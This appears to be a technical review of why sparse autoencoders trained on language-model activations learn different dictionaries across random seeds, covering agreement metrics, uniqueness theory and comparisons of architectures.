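# Training sparse autoencoders to learn the same dictionary in every run

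## Why two training runs give two dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Each part is a direction in the larger network's activation space and ideally represents one thing, such as text in Arabic script or adverbs of frequency. These directions make up the SAE's dictionary. Researchers label the entries, often with the help of another language model, and use the labeled entries to explain what the larger network does, to monitor it or to change its behavior.

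Training starts from random numbers, and the finished dictionary depends on them. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two SAEs trained on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B. The runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Each SAE had about 131,000 directions, and only about 30% of the directions in one had a close counterpart in the other. Much of the work on the problem has appeared since the first version of the paper in January 2025.

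### What an SAE computes

When a language model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, the activation vector. Call it $x$ and its length $d$. In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart at the AI company Anthropic, $d$ was 512, one number per neuron. Single neurons make poor units of explanation: one neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues therefore looked for vectors that can point anywhere in the space, and wrote each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

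$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i a_i$$

Each $a_i$ is a direction of length one, $z_i \ge 0$ is how strongly that direction is present, and $b$ is a constant offset. On any one input, nearly all the $z_i$ are zero.

An SAE learns the directions and a way of computing the strengths at the same time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, an encoder followed by a decoder:

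$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one unit, called a latent. Each latent has a row in $W_{enc}$, which detects it, and a column in $W_{dec}$, which adds it to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. That column is the latent's atom, and the dictionary is the set of all atoms. A latent's encoder row can point in a different direction from its atom. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar atoms have encoder rows that tilt away from each other, which reduces confusion between the latents.

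Training has to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping few latents active, and there are two common ways to enforce the sparsity. The older one adds a penalty on the sum of the activations, known as the L1 norm:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The quantity people care about is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. L1 is only a stand-in for it. The coefficient $\lambda$ needs tuning before L0 comes out right, and the penalty pulls every activation toward zero, including those that are correct. A TopK SAE drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so that $k$ fixes L0 directly and the loss is the reconstruction error alone:

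$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstruct better than L1 SAEs at the same sparsity, by a margin that grows with size.

Both kinds can accumulate dead latents, which never or almost never activate. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. The reconstruction loss no longer moves a dead latent's atom, so the atom stays near a position that was set by chance and can differ between runs.

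### More atoms than dimensions

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms for the same 512 neurons. The reason for such widths is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in very small networks. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore give many more than $d$ features a direction each, but the features then interfere, so that when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, because they seldom occur together. In one of the toy models, five features had to fit into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature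 was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) supports this intuition with a theorem. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for a linear readout to recover each feature to within a fixed error. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound. For a fixed $k$, the number of storable features can therefore grow exponentially with $d$, though how many a particular language model stores is an empirical question.

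Width also makes an activation's weights ambiguous. Every activation has exactly one set of weights when there are $d$ independent atoms, but infinitely many when there are more atoms than dimensions, and only requiring sparsity can single one out. Finding the sparsest set exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and an SAE's encoder attempts it in a single linear pass. The atoms themselves are also unknown at the start of training.

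### Harmless differences and real ones

Two SAEs can have very different weights and still contain the same dictionary. Reordering the latents of a trained SAE, with each encoder row moved along with its atom, leaves the function it computes exactly the same. So there is no reason for latent 17 in one run to correspond to latent 17 in another run with a different random start. Scale is also arbitrary, because doubling an atom and halving its activation leaves the product $z_i a_i$ unchanged. Training usually fixes the scale by holding every atom at length one. This also prevents the SAE from lowering the L1 penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging its atoms to compensate.

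*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal as "strong feature consistency", which two dictionaries have if reordering and rescaling the atoms of one makes it identical to the other. A real difference is one that remains after this step, where one dictionary has an atom pointing in a direction that no atom in the other shares.

### Where the randomness enters

A seed can control the starting weights and the batch order, which is the sequence in which training presents the activations. Batch order matters because each small update to the weights depends on the current batch. Bricken and colleagues' recipe uses both random initial weights and a shuffled pool of activations.

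Published comparisons differ in which source of randomness they vary. Paulo and Belrose, like Song and colleagues, changed only the starting weights and trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues used a seed that set both the starting weights and the samples of text. Fel and colleagues, who proposed the "archetypal" SAE in 2025, varied the batches but started every run from the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung, who drew up this comparison in *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), regard the starting weights as the primary source of instability. In their view, a method that fixes these weights therefore has an advantage before training begins.

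Holding the order of the training data fixed better isolates the effect of initialization. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), who also held it fixed in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, warn that a shared order probably makes dictionaries easier to match. The results may therefore overstate how well dictionaries would match between two laboratories working separately, which would share neither the initial weights nor the order.

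Researchers can easily reuse a seed across SAEs without noticing. Another group had reported successfully matching latents between SAEs on neighboring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the Google DeepMind team behind those SAEs that it had initialized all of them with the same seed, and they suspect that the matching depended on this.

### Three ways to measure agreement

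Every usual measure begins with a table of cosine similarities between the atoms of the two dictionaries. The cosine is 1 for atoms that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones; 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Take two dictionaries, A and B, with three atoms each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| **A3** | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

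Hungarian matching finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. A1 goes with B1. A2 and A3 are both closest to B2, and only one of them can have it. Giving B2 to A2 leaves A3 with B3, for 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90. Giving it to A3 leaves A2 with B3, for 0.55 + 0.62 = 1.17, which is better. The three matched cosines are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.62, and their mean is about 0.71. Song and colleagues call this mean, with absolute values taken first, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC:

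$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\cos(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)})|$$

where $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the atoms of the two dictionaries and $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. The absolute value is a slightly generous convention for SAEs. Their activations are never negative, so an atom and its exact opposite do opposite things, yet they count as a perfect match.

Mean maximum cosine is simpler. It matches each atom of A to its nearest neighbor in B and allows repeats. A2 and A3 now both match B2, which leaves B3 unmatched. The maxima are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.62, and their mean is about 0.72. Starting from B instead gives maxima of 0.95, 0.62 and 0.55, with a mean of about 0.71. Because the two directions can give different means, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages them.

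The remaining measure counts the atoms whose match exceeds a threshold, nearly always 0.7. Here only A1 qualifies, one atom in three.

So the same pair of dictionaries scores 0.71, 0.72 or 33%, depending on the measure, and an agreement of 0.80 in one paper may not conflict with 30% in another. The choice between one-to-one matching and nearest neighbors matters much less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) applied both to their SAEs and got sets of matched latents that overlapped by 98%. Many authors prefer nearest neighbors simply because finding them takes less time and memory. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory where Paulo and Belrose did their work, reports that a standard implementation of Hungarian matching took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory at 131,000 latents.

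Lim and colleagues tested whether atoms could pass the 0.7 mark by luck. They rotated one of two dictionaries at random, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other, and no pair reached 0.7. They also checked whether matched latents do the same job, and found that the latents fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations in the sparser SAEs. High cosines can still mislead if all the atoms sit near an average activation that is far from zero. A cosine measures the angle seen from the origin, so these atoms look alike whatever they encode. When Brzozowski and Chung clustered activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the cluster centers had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another. After they subtracted the mean activation, the average was 0.002.

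### The 30% result

Paulo and Belrose worked mostly on Pythia-160M, training TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of its sixth feedforward block over 8 billion tokens of text. Their matching rule is stricter than any of the three measures above. They ran Hungarian matching twice, once on the encoder rows and once on the atoms, and counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each matching. By that rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Overlap depends on an SAE's width and architecture, and in their experiments L1 SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

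The strictness of the matching rule does not fully explain why the dictionaries differ. In an earlier blog post, EleutherAI justified the 0.7 threshold because it excludes over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. The matched cosines also fall into two groups, one high and one low, so the threshold does not cut through the middle of a smooth spread. In the same post, EleutherAI tried a looser rule that requires only the same partner in both matchings, regardless of how similar the partners are. More than 30% of latents still failed it in an SAE with 131,000 latents. The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern, since the post reports a shared fraction of 53% for the 32,768-latent Pythia SAEs, while the later paper reports 42%.

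Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the curve they fitted to the declining share levels off above zero. Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given that description, another language model scored 0.865 out of 1 at distinguishing texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. The latent's assigned partner in a second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated. A researcher with only the second SAE might never learn that the first latent existed.

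Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the loss function, which is nonconvex. It has many local optima, settings of the weights that no small change improves, and different starting points lead to different optima. TopK may make the problem worse, because a tiny change in the weights can abruptly change which latents are among the $k$ largest. These properties explain how two runs can learn different dictionaries, but not why the dictionaries differ so much, and Paulo and Belrose remark that one might have expected the optima to overlap more.

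Later work proposes more specific causes. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the encoder's single pass, whose imprecise activations feed into every update of the atoms. On artificial data with known atoms, they kept a trained L1 SAE's dictionary fixed and solved for the activations separately for each input. The correlation with the true activations rose from 0.83 to 0.98 in the easiest setting. Where training had failed to find the atoms, this made almost no difference, so the activations would have to be improved during training to help. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the data instead. In their account, two runs often find the same region of activation space but divide it differently.

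### Why agreement matters, and the rival responses

Agreement between runs matters in practice mostly because it saves labor and makes results easier to replicate. Labeling a dictionary of a hundred thousand atoms takes a lot of work, and much of it has to be redone if the next run yields different atoms. A circuit, which explains some behavior as a chain of latents, is hard for others to reproduce when their SAE lacks half of those latents. Song and colleagues add a case in which outsiders cannot check at all, because the SAE was trained on private data and its owner publishes only the dictionary and its labels. An atom that turns up in run after run is at least unlikely to be an accident of one initialization. Steering a model through a latent, or deleting a concept from the model, also presupposes that the latent is more than such an accident.

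Researchers differ on what to do when runs disagree. Song and colleagues argue that ordinary TopK SAEs already agree well, with a PW-MCC of about 0.80, if the settings are chosen carefully. Fel and colleagues propose tying the atoms to the data by building each one as a weighted average of real activations. Other proposals constrain training by binding the encoder to the decoder, penalizing large weights, discouraging atoms from resembling each other or imposing an order on the latents, while Choi and colleagues discard the learned encoder altogether. Because single runs vary, some methods use several. Gerasimov and colleagues pool the latents of many SAEs and build a new SAE from those that recur, much as users of independent component analysis have long repeated their runs and kept the recurring components. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability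 with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, instead train SAEs side by side and push them to agree as they learn. Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, concluded that a dictionary is one of several useful ways to divide up the activations.

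## The view that ordinary training can converge on one dictionary

Song and colleagues disputed the pessimism that followed the 30% result. They think carefully chosen TopK SAEs agree well enough across runs that researchers don't need to push runs into agreement or restrict where the atoms may point. They support this with a uniqueness theorem from the older sparse coding literature, and with experiments on two language models and on artificial data whose atoms are known.

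### When only one dictionary fits

The spark condition states when sparsity leaves an activation only one possible set of weights, even though atoms outnumber dimensions. Let $A$ be the matrix whose $n$ columns are the atoms, and call a code $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries differ from zero. The dictionary satisfies the condition at sparsity $k$ if two different $k$-sparse codes never produce the same activation:

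$$A z = A z' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } z, z'$$

Subtracting one $k$-sparse code from another leaves at most $2k$ nonzero entries. The condition therefore holds exactly when every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent, meaning that no atom in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, so the condition is also written $\text{spark}(A) > 2k$. Three directions in a plane, no two of them on one line, satisfy the condition at $k=1$ but not at $k=2$, because any two of them can reproduce every point of the plane.

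For a known dictionary, the condition makes sparse codes unique. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that it can also make an unknown dictionary unique. They construct a set of

$$N = k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

Any dictionary $A$ with $n$ atoms that satisfies the spark condition turns a suitable fixed set of $N$ $k$-sparse codes into $N$ activations. If another dictionary $B$ with $n$ atoms also reproduces these activations exactly from $k$-sparse codes, then $A = BPD$, where $P$ reorders the atoms and $D$ rescales them. Two SAEs that both fitted such data perfectly would thus differ only in these harmless ways.

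The proof is short when $k=1$. Every activation is then a multiple of one atom of $A$ and also of one atom of $B$, so each atom of $A$ lies along some atom of $B$. Two atoms of $A$ cannot lie along the same atom of $B$, since they would be parallel and break the spark condition, so the atoms pair off one to one. For larger $k$, the data contain so many activations built from each group of $k$ atoms of $A$ that at least $k$ of them must share one of the $\binom{n}{k}$ groups in $B$. The group in $A$ and the group in $B$ then span the same subspace. Intersecting such subspaces step by step leaves the lines along which the individual atoms lie.

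### Testing the premises on real activations

Song and colleagues argue that training pushes a TopK SAE toward meeting the theorem's conditions. The TopK rule makes the codes exactly $k$-sparse, and the loss drives the reconstruction error toward zero. For the spark condition, they rely on what they call the round-trip property, which means that the encoder recovers any $k$-sparse code from the activation the decoder produces from it. If two different $k$-sparse codes produced the same activation, the property would fail, because the encoder gives only one output per input and could not return both codes.

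They derive the round-trip property from perfect reconstruction and "reachability", which means that every $k$-sparse code is the encoding of some training example. For any $k$-sparse code $z$, there is therefore a training activation $x$ that the encoder maps to $z$. Perfect reconstruction means that $Az = x$, so encoding $Az$ gives $z$ back.

Real SAEs do have exactly $k$-sparse codes, but they never reconstruct perfectly. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained an L1 SAE on GPT-2 Small activations. With about 36 latents active per token, it left a normalized squared error of 0.061. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) extended the uniqueness theorem to imperfect reconstructions. If the reconstructions are within $\varepsilon$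 of the true signals, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, each true atom has a learned counterpart within $C\varepsilon$. $C$ depends on the dictionary and the data, and there is no known efficient way to compute it in general. So nobody can tell whether an error of 6% is small enough for the guarantee to apply to an SAE.

Reachability fails for any finite dataset, because there are infinitely many $k$-sparse codes. Song and colleagues concede that diverse data can only approximate it. The round-trip property has a worse problem, since O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-layer ReLU encoder cannot recover every $k$-sparse code when atoms outnumber dimensions and $k$ is at least 2. Before the ReLU, the encoder is linear, so its response to a sum of two atoms is the sum of its responses to each. To recover both strengths correctly for every pair, each latent would need to have zero response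 to every atom but its own. That requires $n$ independent readings from a space of fewer than $n$ dimensions, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to a TopK encoder. This is a worst-case result, though, and an encoder may still recover most codes that occur in practice.

A dictionary can satisfy the spark condition even if its encoder fails the round trip. Garfinkle and Hillar show that almost every matrix satisfies it, as long as the space has at least $2k$ dimensions. The SAE behind Song and colleagues' main result needs 40 dimensions and has 768. However, trained dictionaries are not random matrices, and checking whether a given one satisfies the condition is NP-hard. A dictionary with two almost parallel atoms can also barely satisfy the condition, and then even a small reconstruction error can undo the guarantee. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable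 Sparse Autoencoders*, instead use restricted isometry, a related condition that can hold to different degrees. They also prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary and still assign different codes to the same input.

The amount of data is much further from what the theorem requires. For 16,384 atoms and $k=20$, $N$ is about $10^{133}$, while Song and colleagues trained on $5 \times 10^8$ tokens. Hillar and Sommer's version for randomly drawn codes needs $(k+1)\binom{n}{k}$ samples, still about $10^{67}$. Garfinkle and Hillar let the data cover far fewer combinations of atoms, but their general sample count still contains the binomial coefficient. These sample counts are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with less data. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves identifiability under different assumptions, which require at least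 as many samples as features. Any serious SAE run has that many. The shortage of data therefore means that Song and colleagues' conclusion is unproved, but it does not refute it.

Even if the best dictionary is unique, a training run may also fail to find it. Hillar and Sommer leave open when learning algorithms converge. Paulo and Belrose's explanation, that different starting weights lead to different local optima, is compatible with the theorem because most of those optima could be imperfect fits. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimize the SAE's own loss under certain conditions, but only in the limit where almost every input contains a single feature.

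### Artificial data with known atoms

Song and colleagues generated artificial data by drawing a random dictionary and building each sample from a few of its atoms, with Gaussian strengths. They then measured recovery, which is PW-MCC computed against the true dictionary instead of a second run. In the simplest experiment, the dictionary had 16 atoms in eight dimensions, each sample used three of them, and the SAE had exactly 16 latents and the correct $k$. Recovery reached 0.97 for the TopK SAE and 0.63 for the L1 SAE. There are 560 ways to choose three atoms from 16, so the 50,000 samples supplied about 89 for each. The random version of the theorem requires four per combination, so this experiment did meet the data requirement.

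In only eight dimensions, even unrelated directions get high scores. Among 16 random directions, the one nearest to a given atom typically has an absolute cosine near 0.7, and one-to-one matching lowers the average only somewhat. The L1 SAE's score of 0.63 is therefore about what random directions would get.

Song and colleagues then gave TopK SAEs too many latents, or too few:

| Setting | True atoms | SAE atoms | Active per sample | Recovery | Agreement between runs |
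|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Too many | 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too few | 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With too many atoms, each run recovers the true atoms but the runs still disagree. Song and colleagues call the cause selection ambiguity. When 160 latents share 80 true atoms, several latents can be good approximations of the same atom, and which ones a run learns depends on chance. The scores also differ because recovery uses only the 80 SAE atoms that best match the truth, whereas agreement averages over all 160. If those 80 atoms also matched across runs at about 0.95, the surplus atoms would have to average only about 0.6 to produce the agreement score of 0.77. Garfinkle and Hillar's theoretical guarantee also weakens as the dictionary grows. It covers fewer true atoms with each surplus one and, for $k$ above 1, covers none by the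 time the dictionary is twice the true size.

An SAE with too few atoms cannot represent everything, and runs differ in what they leave out or merge. The recovery of 0.75 is modest. Companion experiments with the same numbers of atoms used 20 dimensions, where the nearest of 800 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.67 with a given atom.

Language adds very unequal frequencies: a few words and concepts are common, and a long tail is rare. To imitate this, Song and colleagues split 800 true atoms into ten clusters, made some clusters far more common than others, and trained SAEs with 80 atoms. The number of SAE atoms that went to cluster $i$ roughly followed

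$$D_i = n\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.4$$

where $p_i$ is the cluster's share of the data. Because $\beta$ exceeds 1, common clusters get more than their share. In the mildest setting, the commonest cluster supplied 34% of the data and by this formula gets nearly half of the SAE's atoms, while the rarest supplied 3% and gets one or two. Recovery was better for the common clusters.

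Song and colleagues conclude that a single SAE can have too many atoms for common concepts and too few for rare ones. Here, even the most common cluster had fewer SAE atoms than true atoms, so the experiment illustrates only the shortage. In a larger simulation, with 400,000 true atoms and an SAE with 1,000, latents that fired more often were more alike across runs.

They also tried wrong values of $k$ on data with eight active atoms per sample. Recovery peaked at $k=8$, fell steeply below it and declined gently above it. They therefore advise erring toward a $k$ 1.2 to 1.5 times too large when the true sparsity is unknown. These data had only eight dimensions, so no 16 atoms could be linearly independent. This violates the spark condition, so the theorem cannot explain the peak.

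### Agreement on language models

For the main test, Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. The best TopK SAE reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 (0.818 in their detailed results), the highest of the seven architectures they compared. Chance explains almost none of this agreement, because in 768 dimensions the nearest of 16,384 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of only about 0.15. On Google's larger Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and two seeds, the best TopK SAE reached 0.79. Lim and colleagues later got a mean cosine of 0.80 on Pythia-160M with nearest-neighbor matching and a different layer, width and $k$. Agreement of about 0.80 is strong for SAEs without any mechanism to make them agree, but it is well short of the near-identical dictionaries that the theorem would give if its premises held.

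Some latents have counterparts well below the average of 0.80. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe both latents in each matched pair and rate the similarity of the descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. About 83% of the pairs were in the higher range, so roughly one latent in six had a partner that usually did something else. In Lim and colleagues' stricter test, 67% of latents had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other two runs.

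Common latents agreed better than rare ones:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The climb from 0.51 to 0.96 depends on the two extreme groups, which together hold about 1% of the latents. For the rest, the means run from 0.74 to 0.89, and latents of similar frequency vary by more than that. Lim and colleagues tried to predict from frequency alone which latents of a Pythia-160M SAE would recur. Given one stable and one unstable latent, they could identify the stable one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They had excluded latents that fired fewer than about 76 times per million tokens, which would remove the two rarest groups in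 the table. The two findings are consistent if rarity reduces agreement mostly among the rarest latents.

Lim and colleagues' best single predictor of whether a latent recurs across runs was how close its atom lies to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Crowded atoms recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected selection ambiguity to make them less stable. Near-duplicate atoms were also very rare. Together, these findings make it unlikely that surplus latents competing for the same concept explain most of the disagreement in these SAEs. A shortage of latents is a more plausible explanation, and Song and colleagues themselves assume that language models have far more concepts than an SAE has atoms.

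How much the unstable latents matter depends on what a researcher is looking for. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these latents respond mostly to infrequent surface patterns in the text, and that each contributes little to the reconstruction or the model's predictions. Unstable latents could still matter to someone searching for a rare but dangerous behavior, and Song and colleagues list better agreement on rare, potentially critical features as an open problem.

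The 0.80 is also a selected figure. For each architecture, Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest final PW-MCC. This suits their claim about what careful choices can achieve, but it does not show what a researcher would get by tuning for reconstruction, as most do. On Pythia-160M, the highest PW-MCC came at $k=20$, the smallest of the six values they tried, which ran up to 640. Reconstruction improves steadily with $k$, so this setting also had the worst reconstruction, and an even smaller $k$ might have given a higher PW-MCC.

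## How architecture, sparsity, width and training length change agreement

Song and colleagues reached an agreement score of 0.80 by choosing the architecture and sparsity that scored highest. Other groups have varied the architecture, sparsity, width, amount of training and training text one at a time. Changes that increase agreement between dictionaries usually worsen reconstruction, but some worsen it far less than others.

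### The reappearance rate

A comparison of two runs shows only whether a latent turned up a second time. To find out how often each latent turns up, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They took one run as the anchor and searched for each of its atoms in the other 95. The reappearance rate of an atom $a_i$ is the share of the other runs that contain an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it:

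$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(a_i, a_j^{(r)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of other runs, $a_j^{(r)}$ is atom $j$ of run $r$, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A latent is stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if its rate is at most 0.05. With 95 other runs, a stable latent recurs in at least 91 of them and an unstable one in at most four.

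Their standard setting was a TopK SAE with $k=64$ and 16,384 latents, trained on a billion tokens at layer 7 of GPT-2. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. Roughly half the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable, so nearly 40% recurred in some runs but not others.

These shares are approximate. For the same setting, one of the paper's comparisons gives 9.8% unstable and 52.2% stable, while another gives 8.0% and 44.7%. A different number of runs could explain the gap, because a latent that recurs 90% of the time will usually appear in 5 out of 5 runs but seldom in at least 91 out of 95. Differences of one or two percentage points between separate experiments therefore mean little.

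### Architectures at the same width

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five kinds of SAE on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
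| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active latents, the L1 SAE had almost no unstable latents, but it left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for the TopK SAE. Worse reconstruction doesn't fully account for the L1 SAE's stability. When the two SAEs reconstructed almost equally well, 0.6% of the L1 SAE's latents were unstable, compared with 5.3% of the TopK SAE's, but the L1 SAE needed 91 active latents for that level of reconstruction and the TopK SAE needed 32.

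BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs but averages $k$. Its results were almost identical to TopK's. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the hard limit on active latents causes most of the instability, regardless of how the SAE enforces it. HierarchicalTopK trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$. This cut the unstable share to 2.8% and lowered explained variance by 0.016.

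JumpReLU seems to offer the best trade-off between stability and explained variance of the architectures in the table. It gives each latent a learned threshold and sets any activation below that threshold to zero. With 93 active latents it matched the explained variance of TopK at $k=80$, and only 3.8% of its latents were unstable, against 11.8% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that its additional L1-like sparsity penalty may be partly responsible. The ranking of the architectures stayed the same when they moved the cosine threshold away from 0.7.

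### Whether L1 or TopK agrees more

Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 SAEs on GPT-2 overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite on two other models. Their L1 SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.474 on Pythia-160M, against 0.818 for TopK, and 0.572 on Gemma 2 2B, against 0.790 for TopK.

The difference in measures doesn't explain the conflict. In the GPT-2 experiment, 81% of the L1 SAE's latents had a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs, so the mean similarity to the nearest atom was at least 0.54, compared with 0.474 on Pythia-160M.

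Hyperparameter choice explains little more of the gap between L1 and TopK. Song and colleagues tuned both for agreement. On Pythia-160M, the best L1 penalty was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have done better. On Gemma, however, the best penalty was in the middle of the range, and L1 still trailed TopK by 0.22.

Sparsity is harder to rule out, because the L1 SAEs may have had many more active latents than the TopK SAEs they were compared with. But when L0 rose from 62 to 91 in the GPT-2 comparison, the L1 SAE's stable share fell by less than five percentage points, so the difference in L0 would have to be very large to halve the agreement.

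Dead and nearly dead latents are the most convincing explanation. Song and colleagues report that their L1 SAEs had many more of these latents than their TopK SAEs did, and that they pulled the average down. As a rough estimate, if live latents agreed at 0.8 and dead ones at the chance level of about 0.15, half the latents would have to be dead to bring the mean down to 0.474. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with the auxiliary loss against dead latents, and only 0.3% of their L1 latents were unstable, so hardly any can have stayed near their random starting positions.

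Choi and colleagues ran the closest check, using the same language model and number of training tokens as Song and colleagues, and nearly the same measure. With about 32 latents active, their L1 SAEs agreed at 0.90 and their TopK SAEs at 0.84. The L1 SAEs again explained less variance, 0.84 against 0.90 for TopK. These SAEs had 3,072 latents, against 16,384 in Song and colleagues' experiment, so width as well as the training recipe could explain why L1 agreement was much higher here.

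On the image model CLIP, with 12,288 latents and about 128 active, Choi and colleagues measured higher agreement for TopK (0.558) than for L1 (0.525). They also found that L1 SAEs tend to contain duplicates, several atoms that point in nearly the same direction, whereas dead latents accumulated mostly in the TopK family. Duplicates can inflate agreement. If two runs both contain five copies of an atom, all five have a good match, although the runs share only one direction. This may explain some of L1's lead elsewhere.

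Song and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect TopK to win, namely the uniqueness theorem, and their artificial data with eight dimensions bore it out. Larger artificial data point the other way. Choi and colleagues built activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active atoms each, and measured how closely the learned atoms matched the true ones:

| True atoms | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|
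| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 |

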